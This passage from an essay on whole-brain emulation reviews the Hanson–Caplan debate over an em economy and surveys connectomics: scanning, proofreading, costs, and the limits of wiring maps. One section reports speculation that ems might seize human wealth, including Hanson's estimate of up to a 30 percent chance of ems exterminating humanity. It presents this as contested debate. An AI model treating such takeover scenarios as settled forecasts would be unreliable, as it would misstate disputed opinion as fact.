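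Caplan is right that delays would matter far more in such an economy. If output doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold during a six-month planning dispute. Growth would also soon reach physical limits. One of Hanson's readers calculated that if industry started from today's cement tonnage and doubled every month, it could surround the sun with thin solar cells in about two years. But one chance in a million is hard to defend, because standard growth models can predict much faster growth once factories make substitutes for human workers, as Hanson noted in a later post, *Caplan Debate Status*.

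AI has since led economists to study bottlenecks more closely. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls them weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. According to Conversable Economist (2026), Jones has also pointed out that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

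A simple model shows how severe this effect can be. In the model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another (their elasticity of substitution is one half), workers in unlimited supply take over tasks that make up a share $s$ of the economy, and nothing else improves. Output can then rise to at most $1/(1-s)$ times its old level. Taking over 80 percent of the economy would allow a fivefold increase, and 99 percent a hundredfold one. A 4,096-fold increase would require taking over about 99.98 percent.

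Ems might come closer to this than most other software, since they could control robots and do whatever mental work their originals did. Karnofsky argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that they wouldn't need to do every job, because they could multiply as long as they and their robots could make and power computers. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what ems would produce and why, Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its workers need to survive, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. The em economy might therefore grow enormously while many services that humans buy hardly changed.

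Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, give the most direct recent answer to the question of what fast growth requires. They agree that a standard textbook model produces explosive growth once machines replace labour. But they think it would happen only if all of these conditions held:

- automation spreads quickly through the whole economy;
- people keep spending heavily on what machines produce, without running into scarce materials or jobs that still need humans;
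- there are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain;
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

They consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Ems would ease the problem of finding buyers, since every em would need to buy computing power, but they would do less to ease shortages of materials.

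Forecasts of how AI will affect economic growth vary widely. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent, rather than the 13 percent that Jones's fastest scenario reaches by 2040. Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026) reports a warning from Anton Korinek, an economist who leads research at Anthropic, that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Most economists expect far less. In a survey led by Ezra Karger and summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists predicted growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050 even if AI progressed extremely rapidly before 2030.

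Caplan had guessed that at least 95 percent of empirical growth economists would share his doubts about ems. The survey results suggest that his guess was good, although the questions were about AI, not ems. Even if the economy grew by 30 percent a year, it would take more than two and a half years to double, which is very slow by Hanson's standards.

### Docility and coercion

Hanson often predicts how ems would behave from how people behave today. Caplan objected that employers would choose to copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who never complained. Hanson replied that human working habits have already varied greatly. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, he argued, yet we can still understand them by analogy with ourselves. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book.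 Caplan judged them 80 percent wrong. Hanson counted 63 percent from Caplan's details and attributed half of that to Caplan's assumption that ems would be literally robot-like. Even by Hanson's count, much of the forecast depends on whom employers would choose.

Caplan also thought that employers would treat ems as slaves. Free workers who are threatened with pain can quit, but ems might have nowhere to go. His main example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. On his blog Bet On It, he argued that an owner's only selfish reason not to enslave workers is not knowing how much they can do. Such an owner might set an impossible quota and punish people who are doing their best. Owners of ems would know what to demand, because they could observe so many copies of the same few people.

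Hanson replied that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he cited research suggesting that owners treated slaves in complex jobs less harshly because harshness was a poor incentive. He added that low em wages would leave little profit in owning ems, and that the first scans would destroy the brain, so people would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment. Hansen (2016) objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that Hanson had reviewed the history of slavery too quickly and that some of his statements were wrong.

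Hanson's point about profits offers ems little protection, since an em on a subsistence wage would have no savings to live on if it refused an order. Employers could also test whether threats or rewards produce better work by running one copy of an em under each, instead of relying on the history of slavery. If threats worked better, competition would favour employers who used them, unless the law prevented it.

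### Whether humans would keep their wealth

Hanson compares humans in an em economy to retirees. Younger people could rob retirees but don't, partly because doing so would endanger the laws that protect everyone's property. Caplan replies that ems would live through thousands of years in one calendar year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over a calendar year would be around 40 percent.

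That figure requires about 100 generations in a year. At Hanson's typical speed and 25 years per generation, there would be only 40, and the chance would be 18 percent. The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, and Caplan treats each generation's decision as independent, though a property system that had survived for centuries might be safer than a new one. But his general point holds. If ems live a thousand times faster than humans, an arrangement that would be stable for centuries of em time might still collapse within one human year.

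Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the em era, which he expected to last a year or two. After the two debated in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent. That is still a very large risk for a future in which humans are supposed to retire comfortably. Caplan expected no revolt because he thought owners would select ems for docility.

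In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and that slaves and segregated classes have often rebelled. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among humans and use the same financial institutions. He also warned against treating uploads as property or taxing them especially heavily. Avoiding such taxes would limit how much governments could raise from uploads to support humans who owned nothing.

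## The case that a human brain could be scanned and mapped

Hanson's em economy starts with scans of about 1,000 people. Nobody has yet scanned a human brain in the detail an emulation would need, but there is a good case that it could be done. Neuroscientists have mapped the entire nervous systems of worms and flies down to single synapses, and they have used the same methods on small pieces of mouse and human cortex. A whole human brain is enormously larger, but its tissue is much the same. Scanning one may therefore require more machines, labour and money, but no new scientific principle.

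Work on dead tissue is also easy to divide. Once a brain has been chemically fixed, its pieces can wait years for imaging, and a laboratory can share them among as many microscopes as it can buy. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that mapping a mammal's brain is technically hard but faces no fundamental limit, whereas recording every neuron in a living mammal at once seems physically impossible.

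### From brain to map

Technicians first have to stop an animal's brain from decaying. As they kill the animal, they pump a fixative such as formaldehyde through its blood vessels, which bonds proteins together so that every cell keeps its shape and position. Then they remove the brain. Large brains are harder to prepare because chemicals seep slowly through tissue, so technicians cut them into slabs, usually about a millimetre thick. The bigger the brain, the harder it is to cut smoothly. A ragged cut causes problems later, when every fibre that crosses it has to be matched up again.

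For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible, and slice it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) The sections have to be this thin because the narrowest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. According to *On human nanoscale synaptome*, one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex required 26,500 sections. Five microscopes imaged them almost continuously for nearly six months and produced over 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of data.

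Each image shows neurons in cross-section, so an axon appears as a small blob. Software lines up the images and works out which blobs in neighbouring sections belong to the same cell. One common program, a flood-filling network, starts from a single point and spreads outwards until it has filled the whole neuron. It can mistakenly break one neuron into pieces (a split error) or join two neurons into one (a merge error). People then look for these errors and correct them by hand, which is called proofreading.

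Even rare errors are a serious problem, because axons are long. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if the images are 20 nanometres apart. Suppose the software loses the trail only once in every 100,000 images. The chance that it follows the axon from end to end is

$$(1-10^{-5})^{50{,}000} \approx 0.61.$$

For an axon ten centimetres long, which crosses 5 million images, the chance is about one in $10^{22}$. Some human axons are longer, running from the brain to the lower spine.

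### Why the brain has to be dead

This process destroys the brain, and no gentler method is close to matching its detail. Light scatters in living tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outermost 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse brain. MRI covers the whole brain but blurs it. Even in a scan with points a tenth of a millimetre across, much finer than an ordinary hospital scan, each point would average over roughly 100,000 synapses. X-rays have shown individual synapses in specially prepared dead tissue, but images that sharp need a radiation dose that would kill a living brain.

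Scanning a living brain has not been ruled out, but it would need a signal that could carry detail a few tens of nanometres across out of the middle of the skull without damaging tissue, and nobody has found one. The first people to be mapped will therefore probably be dead or dying. If a scan misses something important, it can't be repeated, because the first scan will have destroyed the brain.

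### Electron and expansion microscopy

Electron microscopes have produced nearly all existing maps at the level of synapses. The fastest split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan at the same time. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the rate at only 100 to 200 million once they include downtime and sample changes. Electron microscopy also reveals very little about molecules, so it can show that a synapse exists but not which receptor proteins it contains.

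Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve finer detail. Technicians soak a thin section of brain in chemicals that form a gel, then add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue's molecules apart evenly. A light microscope blurs together details less than about 250 nanometres apart, but in tissue that has swollen 16-fold in each dimension, 250 nanometres corresponds to about 16 nanometres of the original brain.

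In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues published LICONN, a method that used this approach to trace every neuron in small samples of mouse brain. It resolved about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth. Software designed for electron microscopy did the first tracing, and the proofread results were about as accurate as the best electron-microscope maps. The team also marked particular proteins with fluorescent antibodies, which let them tell synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it. An emulation might need this kind of information as well as the wiring.

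| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | A few nanometres across a section; depth depends on section thickness | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth with LICONN |
| Speed per microscope | 100–200 million voxels a second, including downtime | 17 million voxels a second with LICONN |
| Molecular information | Very little | More than 20 proteins in one specimen |
| Price of a microscope | \$0.5–10 million | \$175,000–250,000 for a fast model |

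LICONN is slow mainly because its developers used a standard laboratory microscope. Another system, ExA-SPIM, images expanded tissue at 946 million voxels a second, but its resolution is far too coarse to trace every neuron. Nobody has yet built a system that combines LICONN's chemistry with faster optics, but Zanichelli and colleagues think one could match the speed of electron microscopy on much cheaper equipment.

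### Proofreading

People spent 16 years tracing the first worm connectome by hand. Software now does nearly all the tracing, and correcting its errors has become the slowest step. According to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, which describes the map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, 29 expert proofreaders worked on the map over three years, for an estimated total of 44 person-years. That is about half an hour for each of the 166,000 neurons in the map.

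Mammals are much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading just the local part of one mouse neuron's axon takes about 40 hours for one of the most difficult types of neuron. Experts working on a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full time for a year. The real total would be higher, because most long axons extend beyond such a small sample and the experts only had to follow the part inside it.

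AI has greatly reduced this work. Google's PATHFINDER generates several ways of assembling a neuron's fragments and checks which result has a plausible shape. Its developers reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed on high-quality images of mouse cortex. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that training PATHFINDER partly on millions of artificial neuron shapes lowered its error rate by 4.4 percent. Januszewski and Rieger calculate that this would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain.

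If 4.4 percent of the proofreading takes 157 person-years, all of it would take roughly 3,600. That is a large but imaginable project, equivalent to about 700 people working for five years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so at the same rate it would take 8.6 million person-years. Dividing the 300 billion hours by 84 gives a similar answer of nearly 2 million person-years. Software would have to remove almost all of the remaining work before anyone could proofread a human brain.

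Other tools automate specific parts of the job. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on corrections people had already made to the male fly map. They estimate that it would deliver 90 percent of the value of one proofreading procedure at a fifth of the cost. The model also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons automatically, which would have taken a person four years, though this raised the share of connections in the map by only 1.3 percentage points. The tracing tool in *Probe-EM* (2026) needs no training on new data and reduced manual proofreading time by a third.

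*ConnectomeBench2* (2026) may be the most encouraging result for human brains. It contains over 700,000 expert proofreading decisions from mice, humans, zebrafish and flies, and a model trained on them matched human accuracy at correcting splits and spotting merges. The model's confidence also predicted its accuracy well on familiar kinds of tissue, so people might need to check only the low-confidence cases.

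General-purpose AI models are not yet good at proofreading brain maps without extra training. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge from electron-microscope images whether the mapping software had made an error. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both since superseded, scored between 57 and 73 percent with no examples, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After extra training, smaller open models reached about 95 percent on split errors and 91 percent on merge errors, roughly level with a specialist network. But when Li and colleagues trained models only on mouse and fly tissue and tested them on human tissue, the best scores fell to 85 and 77 percent.

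The map of the female fly brain took about three million edits, or 21 for each neuron. If human neurons needed no more than that, a map of a human brain would take about 1.8 trillion edits, and even a checker that got 95 percent of them right would leave around one mistake per neuron. It is unknown whether an emulation could tolerate that many.

### Barcodes for neurons

Barcoding makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which acts as a label throughout the cell. If software loses track of an axon at a damaged section, it can find the same label on the other side. This would make errors in tracing axons over long distances much less important.

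The non-profit E11 Bio is developing a version called PRISM, which combines barcodes with expansion microscopy. It uses 18 proteins, each either present or absent, which gives $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ possible labels. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, PRISM made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour.

The labels don't have to be unique. Twenty-five proteins would give about 34 million combinations, so more than 2,000 neurons in a human brain would share each one. But two neurons with the same label would rarely be confused unless they touched. If each neuron connects to about 4,000 others, the chance that one of them has the same label is about 4,000 in 34 million. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that around 10 million neurons in a human brain would be connected to another with the same label, and their positions would help to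 tell many of those apart.

Getting the labels into the cells is a bigger problem. Only living neurons can make the proteins, so researchers use viruses to deliver the genes before death. The best virus that Zanichelli and colleagues cite for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. To barcode a human brain, doctors would have to infect nearly every neuron of a living person with an engineered virus. Barcodes therefore look much more promising for mice than for the first human scans.

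### What a human map would cost

The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about \$16,500 for the original worm connectome to about \$100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. On the report's website, they project a cost of about \$1 by 2030 and set budget thresholds of \$1 billion for a mouse and \$100 billion for a human.

| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
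|---|---|---|
| \$100 | \$7 billion | \$8.6 trillion |
| \$14 | \$1 billion | \$1.2 trillion |
| \$1 | \$70 million | \$86 billion |

A human map would therefore meet its threshold at just over \$1 a neuron. The projected date looks optimistic, however. The cost fell from \$16,500 to \$100 in about 40 years, halving roughly every five years. At that pace it would reach \$1 around 2060, and reaching it by 2030 would require a halving every nine months. A human brain also has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's but only about a million times as many neurons, so there is some 30 times as much tissue to image and trace for each neuron.

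*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks down the cost of mapping a mouse brain by task, using estimates adapted from a report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, expects expansion microscopy to cut imaging costs by a factor of 10 and better software to cut automatic tracing costs by a factor of 10 to 100. Barcodes would remove most of the proofreading. The human figures below are the mouse costs multiplied by 2,400, the ratio of human to mouse brain volume.

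| Task | Mouse, electron microscopy | Human at the same rate | Human with Payne's savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | \$0.3 billion | \$720 billion | \$72 billion |
| Alignment and automatic tracing | \$0.8 billion | \$1.9 trillion | \$19–190 billion |
| Proofreading | \$7–21 billion | \$17–50 trillion | Close to zero |

If AI made proofreading free and nothing else changed, mapping a mouse brain would cost about \$1.1 billion, close to the threshold for a mouse, but a human brain would still cost \$2.6 trillion. Even with all of Payne's savings, a human brain would cost between \$90 billion and \$260 billion, which meets the \$100 billion threshold only at the low end. These figures ignore mass production, which might lower costs further. With PATHFINDER, the proofreading estimates already look too high, but it doesn't make imaging cheaper.

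### How many microscopes it would take

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes, running day and night, would take about four years, or 80 microscope-years, to image a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres. A human brain would take about 190,000 microscope-years, or 38,000 microscopes running for five years. Buying and maintaining that many would cost between \$38 billion and \$760 billion at the range of prices in the paper, and the 91-beam machines are not at the cheap end of that range.

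The mouse figure is a projection. No one has imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution, and real projects have been slower. Five older microscopes took almost six months to image the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. At that speed, a whole mouse brain would need about 1,250 microscope-years and a human brain about 3 million. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate elsewhere that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the 91-beam machines, or at least 200 microscope-years. At that rate, a human brain would need about half a million microscope-years.

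Expansion microscopy could in theory do better. LICONN imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope could cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take around 900,000 microscope-years. ExA-SPIM records voxels about 56 times as fast. If that speed were possible at LICONN's resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years, and 16,000 microscopes at current prices would cost \$3 billion to \$4 billion.

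That comparison makes expansion microscopy look better than it is, because the electron-microscope rate allows for downtime, which reduces a 91-beam machine to less than a tenth of its top speed, while the expansion-microscopy figure of 946 million voxels a second does not. Extra rounds of staining to detect more proteins would also multiply the imaging time. Still, the estimates have improved a great deal. In 2019, *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* cited an estimate that mapping every synapse in one human brain would take about 10 million years with the techniques of the time.

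Storage is a smaller obstacle. At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, a scan of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes). A scan of a human brain would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, around 15 percent of the world's digital storage in 2025. But existing software can compress electron-microscope images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the human scan to about 19 exabytes. A few of the largest data centres could together hold that much.

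### What researchers have mapped by late 2026

| Animal | Most complete map | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete nervous systems | All |
| Fruit fly | Proofread maps of both sexes | All |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged and traced by software; proofreading unfinished | All, in draft |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, partly proofread | 0.2 percent |
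| Human | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, barely proofread | 0.00008 percent |

The first complete map of an adult fly's brain appeared in 2024. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the map contains around 130 million synapses, and volunteers helped to proofread it. A map of the male fly followed in *Cell* in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace signals from the eyes to the muscles. Google and Harvard are preparing to publish a map of a larval zebrafish's brain, which would be the first to cover an entire vertebrate brain.

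Maps of mammal brains are tiny by comparison, and still unfinished. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that proofreaders had made over a million edits to the map by September 2024, but mostly around the neurons that particular studies needed. By early 2025 they had corrected only about 1,700 axons. The human sample, which Jain (2024) announced in *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, has about 16,000 neurons, of which proofreaders have fully corrected 104.

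The next step is to map about 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 percent of the whole. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, is leading one such project with two 91-beam microscopes, and Harvard is leading another. Payne predicted in December 2024 that a complete map of a mouse brain could follow within five years. Januszewski and Rieger wrote in April 2026 that whole mammal brains remain "far out of reach". The Allen Institute wrote in a May 2026 article that a human brain will eventually be emulated, but that this is a few decades away.

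If money is the main obstacle, mapping a human brain depends on finding someone willing to pay for it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the world has spent about \$0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past two decades, so even at \$1 a neuron, a human map would cost more than 170 years of that budget. Harvard's \$33 million project appeared to lose its US government support in 2025, though the work has continued. The Transmitter's *Inside a \$19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the 2024 fly map, plans to spend the next part of his career on small projects for researchers who lack this kind of microscope, rather than on mapping a bigger brain.

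## The case that a map of the brain is not enough

Even a perfect map of a human brain would not show how readily each neuron fires, how strongly it affects its neighbours, or how those properties change as the person learns. Sceptics argue that one map is compatible with many patterns of behaviour, so someone with only the map would have to guess which pattern belonged to the person.

Their usual example is the roundworm. Biologists published a map of its 300 or so neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Ed Boyden's neuroscience lab at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that wiring alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. The lack of an emulation doesn't quite prove this, because few people have tried to build one, and they had little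 data on how the worm's neurons behave. But a circuit of two neurons shows why Deng is probably right.

### One diagram, four kinds of activity

Suppose neurons A and B each have a synapse onto the other, and both receive a steady input that would make either one fire 10 times a second on its own. If both synapses are inhibitory and have strength $w$, a simple model gives firing rates of

$$r_A = \max(0,\ 10 - w\,r_B), \qquad r_B = \max(0,\ 10 - w\,r_A).$$

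If the synapses are excitatory, the minus signs become plus signs. The wiring diagram is the same in every row of this table:

| Synapses | Strength $w$ | Do the neurons tire? | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitatory | 0.5 | No | Both fire 20 times a second |
| Inhibitory | 0.5 | No | Both fire about 7 times a second |
| Inhibitory | 2 | No | One fires 10 times a second and the other is silent |
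| Inhibitory | 2 | Yes | They take turns |

When two neurons strongly inhibit each other, whichever becomes slightly more active silences the other. If slow ion channels then make the active neuron less and less excitable, its partner eventually starts firing and silences it in turn. Circuits that alternate like this, called half-centre oscillators, help produce rhythms such as walking and swimming.

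Recording the neurons' activity narrows the range of models that could explain a circuit, but does not always leave only one. *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents* describes a flexible model fitted to the voltages in a half-centre oscillator. The model predicted the voltages well, but it attributed part of the current from the synapses to the cells' own ion channels. Such a mistake might do no harm until the synapse changed, for example because the animal learned something that weakened it. The real circuit would then respond differently from the model.

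The same problem arises in larger models. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes ten versions of a mouse cortex model that were trained without being constrained to match laboratory measurements of synaptic strength. These versions matched recorded brain activity about as well as the constrained ones did, but with different patterns of strong and weak connections.

### What the diagram leaves out

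Modern scans recover some of the missing properties, especially when technicians label proteins as well as tracing the wiring.

| Property | What it affects | What scans of dead tissue can show |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and sign of each synapse | How much one neuron excites or inhibits another | Size and number of contacts give a rough strength; protein labels can give the sign |
| Receptor types | How fast a neuron responds to a signal, and for how long | Very little with electron microscopy; antibodies can label selected types |
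| Ion channels | How easily a neuron fires, and whether it fires in bursts | The same as for receptors |
| Gap junctions | Electric current that flows directly between touching cells | Hard to find with electron microscopy; expansion microscopy has revealed them in glia |
| Neuropeptides | Activity across many cells, for seconds to hours | Labels could show which cells make a peptide or have its receptor, but not when they release it |
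| Glial cells | The chemical surroundings of neurons, and perhaps their signalling | Shapes and positions |

Neuropeptides are small signalling molecules that can drift away from the cell that released them and act on any cell with a matching receptor. A wiring diagram therefore doesn't show where their signals go. The worm C. elegans has more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 pairings of a peptide with a receptor.

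Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled in ways that the map did not predict, because neurons were also communicating outside their synapses. The experiment is better evidence than the lack of a working worm emulation, since it compares the map directly with neural activity. But worms may be an extreme case. Few of their neurons are thought to fire spikes, and nobody knows how much neuropeptides contribute to information processing in a human brain.

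### From milliseconds to decades

Brain processes span at least twelve orders of magnitude in time, and modellers understand the fastest ones best. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how ion channels in a squid's axon produce a spike. Modellers still use equations of this kind, which closely reproduce the voltage of many types of neuron once someone has measured the channels.

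A synapse's recent activity affects how strongly it responds over the next few seconds. In one standard model, a synapse has a pool of resources, and each spike uses up a fraction of what remains. If that fraction is one half, three spikes in quick succession produce responses of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of the maximum. The pool refills during a pause. Other synapses briefly become stronger with use. Simple models of these short-term changes fit laboratory data well.

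Long-term plasticity is harder to model. A common rule strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. The simplest versions make wrong predictions when neurons fire quickly or in bursts, so modellers add further rules, such as ones for calcium entering the cell. They also have to prevent a runaway effect, in which a strong synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more often and so becomes stronger still. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones, which changes the map itself.

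To learn the real rules by which synapses change, researchers would need to see the same synapse before and after a change, along with the molecules that caused it. Electron and expansion microscopy use dead tissue, so they show each synapse at only one moment. In a living mouse, researchers can follow some synapses near the brain's surface for weeks under a microscope, but they can see few of the molecules involved. They can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not learn as they would in a brain.

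Modellers could avoid the problem by keeping every synapse fixed at its scanned strength. The emulation might still talk, recognise its family and remember its childhood. It could follow a sentence, because ongoing activity and short-term plasticity can hold information for seconds, but it would not form lasting memories. It would resemble Henry Molaison, an American who, after brain surgery in 1953, could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. Molaison could still learn new physical skills with practice, but the emulation could not.

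Such an emulation might be able to do short jobs, especially if it wrote itself notes or its owner restarted it for each task. But unlike a digital person, it could not learn a trade or permanently change its opinions.

### Errors in the learning rules

An error in the wiring stays where it is, whereas an error in a learning rule can grow. Suppose a faulty rule makes a synapse stronger than it should be by $b$ percentage points each day, while stabilising mechanisms remove a fraction $k$ of the accumulated error. The error then changes from one day to the next according to

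$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + b.$$

If $b$ is 1 and nothing corrects the error, the synapse is 365 percent too strong after a year. If stabilising mechanisms remove a tenth of the error each day ($k = 0.1$), the error levels off at $b/k = 10$ percent. Real neurons have such mechanisms, but the best understood ones keep a neuron's overall activity near a set level instead of returning each synapse to its correct strength. They might protect an emulation from seizures without preserving its memories or character.

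People who think learning rules are especially delicate point to how easily chemistry affects the mind. Sedatives such as diazepam can stop people from forming new memories while they can still talk. Some antidepressants alter how people process emotion. A night without sleep makes it harder for people to retain what they learned the day before. Some studies have linked thinking style to a gene variant that changes a single amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. By contrast, patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that the wiring can tolerate considerable damage.

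This evidence is weaker than it looks. Diazepam strengthens inhibition within milliseconds, so its effects on memory may come from disturbed signalling rather than a changed learning rule. Sleep loss also affects attention, which may explain some of its effects. The COMT example is the weakest, since researchers who pooled many studies found little if any effect of the variant on cognitive tests. People on antidepressants are usually still recognisable to their friends, so brains must tolerate some chemical variation. But an emulation's errors might be much larger than those a drug causes.

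The comparison with brain damage is also misleading. Patients recover partly because the rest of the brain relearns what it has lost, which requires working plasticity, and a small stroke in the wrong place can destroy speech. Wiring errors can matter in models too. Yad and Nabila, in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), found that different reconstructions of one fly circuit could differ as much as the circuits of different flies do, and that the differences could break models trained on the circuit. (Retuning the models might repair some of the damage.)

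The drug and gene studies therefore show that an emulation would need some of the brain's chemistry, but they don't show that mistakes in learning rules would do more harm than mistakes in wiring. The stronger reasons to worry are that errors in learning rules can accumulate and that researchers have no good way to measure the rules.

### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed neuroscientists about how brains store long-term memories and whether anyone could recover them from a preserved brain. In late 2024 they emailed researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory, and people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. The emails reached 4,103 addresses, and the survey received 312 responses, 230 of them complete.

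| Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the structural basis of long-term memory consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that a well-preserved brain keeps enough information to decode some memories? | Median 41% |
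| How likely is it that an emulation could reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour, given a map of its brain and recordings only from other members of its species? | Median 40% |
| How likely is this if there are also recordings from the same animal? | Median 62% |

It is easy to read too much into the answer to the first question. The question was about what the structural basis of memory consists of, so someone who thought that memory also depended on ongoing activity could still agree. A neuroscientist might also believe that synapses store memories but doubt that anyone could work out how they encode them.

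The medians of 41 and 40 percent are oddly close. Anyone with an emulation that remembered what the animal remembered could recover at least some memories by testing it. Respondents should therefore have rated decoding some memories as noticeably more likely than building such an emulation, unless they thought that a preserved brain would keep either nearly everything or nothing useful. Answers about decoding also clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so hardly anyone may have given an answer near the median.

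Respondents valued recordings from the individual animal. *How likely is brain preservation to work*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, takes their main objection to be that static structure is not enough. Nobody knows how to record every neuron in a living human brain, so the median of 40 percent is closer to the human case than the 62 percent. The 40 percent estimate is still for ideal preservation, which hospitals might not achieve.

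The survey has other weaknesses. Fewer than one in twelve people contacted responded. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing for the abolition of death, so they are not neutral about brain preservation. But the invitation described the survey only as being about memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for preservation responded at a higher rate than others. The memory specialists' median for decoding was 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for the conference group, but there were too few specialists to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

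The median respondent expected an even chance that someone would have emulated a worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. These dates show what a sample of neuroscientists expected in 2024, but they are weak evidence about what is possible. The survey shows most clearly that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail memory requires. Its questions about emulation concerned old memories, so it is even weaker evidence about whether an emulation could learn.

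Heart surgery provides firmer evidence about old memories. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out in *Structural brain preservation* (2024) that patients generally keep their long-term memories and personalities afterwards. A scan would therefore not need to capture the brain's activity at the moment of death. But cooling preserves receptors, ion channels and other proteins as well as the wiring, so these operations cannot show that the wiring alone is enough.

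### Inferring function from structure

A map may be more useful if modellers also know what a circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network wired like the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They adjusted the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses until it could detect motion in videos, without fitting it to recordings from flies. Srinivas Turaga, who led the work, reports in *Building a connectome constrained model of the fruit fly visual system* that the network's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 studies. The approach should work better where each neuron connects to only a few others, as is usual in brains.

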